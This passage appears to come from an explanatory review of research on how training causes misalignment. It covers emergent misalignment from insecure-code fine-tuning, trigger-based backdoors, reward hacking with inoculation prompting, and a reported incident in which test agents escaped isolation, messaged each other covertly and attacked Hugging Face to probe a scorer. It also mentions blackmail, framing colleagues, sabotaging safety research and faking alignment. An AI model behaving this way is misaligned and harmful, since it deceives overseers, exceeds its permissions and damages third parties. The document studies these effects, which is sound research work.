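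Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The probability depends on how we choose the line. Likewise, we can't say how likely a goal is without knowing how training produces goals.

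Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training won't produce one. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that people could once have said the same about overfitting, the failure to generalise beyond the training data, and would have been wrong.

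However, overfitting was a real problem, and engineers worked hard to prevent it. Without regularisation, the small adding networks never generalised beyond their training pairs. So the success of modern networks doesn't show that the worry was unfounded, and people have had less practice at preventing scheming than at preventing overfitting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works.

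Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a definite goal that could be counted. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots. They think there is no fact about which of these it is aiming at, and that attributing a goal just summarises behaviour. But we can still ask, without using the word "goal", what a system will do when the things it responds to, like flies and dots, no longer occur together. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

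Li and colleagues trained networks on bracket data that fit two rules, counting the brackets and checking their nesting. Treating the rules as equally likely would have been badly wrong for one-layer networks, which never learned to check nesting, but it took many training runs to find this out. With only one run of a large model, we can say that several motives would fit the rewards, but not how often such training would lead to each.

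### Training on insecure code

A short extra stage of training takes much less compute to repeat than a whole run, so researchers can change one feature of it at a time. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect first reported in 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. On new requests, the model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, as expected. It also produced answers saying that AIs should enslave humans, and one suggesting a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

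Training on secure code had no such effect. Nor did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the cause wasn't simply a loss of earlier safety training. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a harmless reason for wanting it, which in the original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, was a computer security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned either.

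The same insecure code led to a different result when the request changed, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the code seems to reveal, which fits the idea that training examples are evidence about a character. The control also shows that a model could learn from these answers without becoming generally malicious.

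The control model may instead have learned to be misaligned only after a request for insecure code. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request, and these models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. A request for insecure code might act as a similar trigger for the control model. One way to check would be to put such requests into the test conversations.

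Betley and colleagues also followed the process in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using five seeds and a checkpoint every ten steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code first differed in how they wrote code. Their misalignment diverged later, after about 40 steps, and then kept growing. This change was much more gradual than in the Bayesian calculation, where two examples were nearly enough. The version of the model without post-training also became misaligned, so the connection between insecure code and general malice doesn't depend on post-training. That supports Marks and colleagues, who trace the connection to the characters in the pretraining text.

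Another result fits their account less well. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using continuations that another model had written after being told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but often included numbers such as 666. The resulting model was most misaligned when a question resembled the training examples in form. If training had simply changed the Assistant's character, the form of the question should have mattered less.

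### Permission to cheat

Betley and colleagues supplied the bad answers, but a model can also learn bad behaviour by trial and error. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with such flaws. As Jose and Stastny summarise in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned to cheat, and they also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to accept their training. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call giving such instructions inoculation prompting.

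Marks and colleagues compare it to a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully learns to act. The behavioural selection model can explain the result too. When the instructions allow cheating, a pattern of obeying instructions also leads to cheating, so the reward may strengthen obedience instead of a willingness to break rules. The result is good evidence that the instructions matter, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts.

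Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, with five runs per condition. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. In another replication, however, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. So the effect isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but it doesn't always occur, and these studies don't show why.

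Jose and Stastny then tried to change what the model believed before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. On every behavioural test, the model then appeared to have adopted this view. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved more of its own cheating.

But when these models learned to cheat, they became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would get the four highest scores only once in 126 times. The documents also raised misalignment somewhat on the blackmail test before any cheating.

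This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the persona account, on which teaching a model that cheating is acceptable should make cheating weaker evidence of a bad character. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment instead of replacing it. When they used documents to create a new association between cheating and particular ethical opinions, the models that learned to cheat did acquire those opinions. The experiment also shows that a behavioural explanation can fail in a way that only further training reveals, since someone who had only questioned the model would have predicted the wrong result.

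### Explaining the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents running these models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

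The two reports draw on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which became more common during the runs | OpenAI | Records of training, including the models' written reasoning |
| Agents learned during training to share information through unofficial channels | OpenAI | Records of training |
| Impossible tasks and long working times made the behaviour more likely | OpenAI | Which agents took part, and on which tasks |
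| The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks | Wijk and colleagues | The agents' written reasoning |
| The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked | Wijk and colleagues | The agents' reasoning and messages |

OpenAI's explanation by training is the kind that the behavioural selection model leads us to expect. In one training task, an agent copied a hidden reference answer and was rewarded for it. When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs behind the main model, it found that agents tried to probe systems outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms became much more common.

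These trends come from observing past training runs. They fit the claim that reward strengthened a willingness to cheat, but they would also fit a model that was always willing and got better at finding opportunities. OpenAI also says that it looked for such behaviour with hindsight, which leaves the explanation open to the just-so-story objection. A direct test would be to return to a checkpoint from before the rise, fix the tasks that rewarded cheating, and continue training to see whether the rise still occurred.

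The behavioural evidence helps explain why some agents went looking for another way out when others with the same training didn't. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. If agents attempted all the tasks equally often, they discussed each unsolved task, on average, about 47 times as often as each of the others. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such behaviour over 100 times less common. So training may explain why the model was disposed to do this, but not why it happened in the test rather than in ordinary use.

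The agents' written reasoning is most useful for explaining their motives. In July, before anyone had published this reasoning, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not even have thought of this as cheating. OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues disagree that this was the main aim of the attack. The agents had found a way to produce answers within hours, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, it made no such check. This mistaken belief explains why the agents went on to attack Hugging Face instead of submitting the answers they had.

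Written reasoning isn't a perfect record of what causes a model's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to read in a few days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI had asked them to study mainly the week of the attack rather than the earlier incidents during training. They could therefore say a good deal about what the agents were trying to do, but not why training had produced agents that would try it.

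Their evidence also bears on the behavioural selection model. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have no obvious reason to help the others, yet some agents joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Some of them thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have believed they had little to lose. OpenAI suggests that this cooperation generalised from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. Either explanation could be right. The agents' excitement on finding one another ("OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board") sounds much like that of a human character. In the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one agent refuses to take part because it considers the activity malicious.

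### From small experiments to the largest models

The experiments on reward hacking make it plausible that rewarded cheating can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's models had also earned rewards by cheating, but the experiments don't show that this led to the incident. Jose and Stastny gave their models hints about how to cheat and trained them on 103 problems for 24 steps, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a huge variety of tasks, most of which presumably rewarded honest work.

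The kind of misbehavior also differed. The models in the experiments became willing to blackmail people and frame colleagues. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to deceive the automatic graders, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents' behavior looks more like habits that training had rewarded than like a generally malicious character. But the agents had few chances in the test tasks to show malice for its own sake, so this is only weak evidence against the persona account.

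Results from weaker models may also fail to hold for stronger ones. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Someone who had tested only the weaker models would have concluded that the effect hardly existed. These models also differ in their data and post-training, so we can't attribute the increase to size or ability alone, and three points are too few to reliably predict the effect in a much more capable model.

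Extra training also leaves most of a model's training history unchanged. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code with and without a harmless explanation, which showed that the unexplained code made it misaligned but not which parts of its pretraining had connected insecure code with malice. Data attribution has the same limitation, because its best predictions for single runs cover only the last stage of training. The safest conclusions to apply to a larger model are therefore qualitative. Rewarding a narrow behaviour can have wide effects, and the accompanying instructions can change those effects. Researchers have to test the larger model itself to find out how large the effects will be and whether a given remedy will work.

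The developer can do some of this without repeating the whole run, by continuing from a saved checkpoint with one change. METR has called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation would cost much less than retraining the model, and a few continued runs with different seeds would show whether removing the rewarded cheating makes any difference.
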